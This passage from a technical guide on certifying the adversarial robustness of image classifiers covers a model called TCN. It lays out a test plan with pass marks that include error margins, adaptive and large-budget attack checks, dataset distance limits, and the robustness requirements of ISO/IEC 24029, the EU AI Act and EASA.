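| Clean accuracy on 10,000 fresh inputs | All five | Five accuracies |
| Minimum-norm attacks, several combined | All five | Five upper curves and the joint curve |
| AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 | All five | A check on the upper curves |
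| Adaptive attacks | All five | Lower upper curves, if they succeed |
| Verifier with a fixed time limit | Each nonzero setting at its own budget | Certified accuracy and the share undecided |
| Attacks at 12/255, 16/255 and 128/255 | All five | How fast robustness ends, and whether the attacks work |
| ℓ2, ℓ1, colour and pixel-moving attacks | All five, on 1,000 inputs | Separate curves, outside the claim |

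The certifier should set the passing marks before testing and include the margin of error in them. Suppose the maker claims at least 60% certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 when the setting is also 2/255, and makes one similar claim for each other setting. Only errors in the maker's favour matter here, so each claim gets a one-sided 1% chance of error, which gives a margin of 1.52 points. To pass the 60% claim, the model needs a measured certified accuracy of at least 61.52%.

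RobustBench uses adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, when AutoAttack's warning flag suggests that its result may be unreliable. RobustBench also excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimization for each input, because standard attacks often fail on them. TCN at a fixed setting has none of these features by design, so AutoAttack is a reasonable starting point. Dual smoothing is random and would need other tests.

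An adaptive attack on a conditioned model can take the adversarial examples that worked at one setting and try them at the other four. The settings share nearly all their weights, so many examples may transfer. If the gradients at setting 8/255 mislead PGD, examples from setting 0 or 4/255 may still work there, either as they are or as starting points for a new search. Trying an example at another setting takes a single forward pass. If a program chooses the setting from the image, the attack has to include that program and use gradients through it where they exist.

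Attacks above 8/255 can show whether a training method has pushed the decision boundary only just past the training budget. Risse and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures in the same format), where the robustness curves of networks trained with MMR + AT bend near the training budget. A model whose accuracy collapses at 9/255 may satisfy a claim about 8/255, but a user should know about the collapse, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255.

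The attack at 128/255 is a large-budget check like the one described for TCN. At that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives this grey picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can be at most 10%. If the measured robust accuracy is much higher, the attack is faulty.

The tests in other norms show the limits of the ℓ∞ claim but can't support it. Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve of a linear classifier. When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve, so a certifier can't infer a network's ℓ2 curve by rescaling its ℓ∞ curve.

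### What more tests can't cover

The 95% confidence applies only to the population that supplied the inputs. Daytime photographs don't support a claim about pictures taken at night. Groups within the sample also have wider margins than the whole sample. If 500 of 10,000 pictures were taken at night, the margin for their robustness curve is 6.1 points. A certifier who cares about night-time accuracy should plan in advance to collect more night-time pictures.

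Testing more inputs doesn't compensate for a weak attack either. At 8/255, TCN's accuracy on ResNet-18 was almost 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a margin of 1.63 points around the PGD figure would have been far too narrow for a claim about robust accuracy.

At large budgets, the meaning of an error also becomes uncertain, because the attacker may change what the picture shows. Risse and colleagues' measurements give limits for other datasets as well as CIFAR-10, each equal to half the smallest distance between images of different classes:

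| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it | Customary ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.031 |

In ℓ2, the smallest distance on CIFAR-10 is 3.61, so the limit is about 1.8. Dai and colleagues' ℓ2 attacks exceed this limit, going up to 2.5. The direct effect on their scores is probably small because few pairs are that close, but a label can stop fitting a picture long before the picture turns into another one from the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label at a budget of only 8/255.

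If a perturbation changes what an image shows, a classifier that keeps the old label counts as robust even though it is wrong. Above some budget, higher robust accuracy is therefore no longer desirable. The certifier can look for that budget by showing people a few hundred successful adversarial images at each of several budgets, without the original labels. If most viewers no longer choose the original label at 16/255, robust accuracy at that budget shouldn't count in the model's favour.

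### Standards and law

The main standards and laws don't specify which budgets to test. ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods, which include the verifiers described earlier. Neither part prescribes a general value or range of ε, because a suitable value depends on the application.

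Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, but it does not specify a norm, budget or test. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards with the technical detail.

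In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and robust in adverse conditions. The applicant must define that domain. This comes closer to asking for a range than Article 15 does, but it sets no general perturbation budget.

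Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker has tested it. For a conditioned model, a maker could state the norm and, for each allowed setting, the budget, the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, because a single percentage would give readers very little information.
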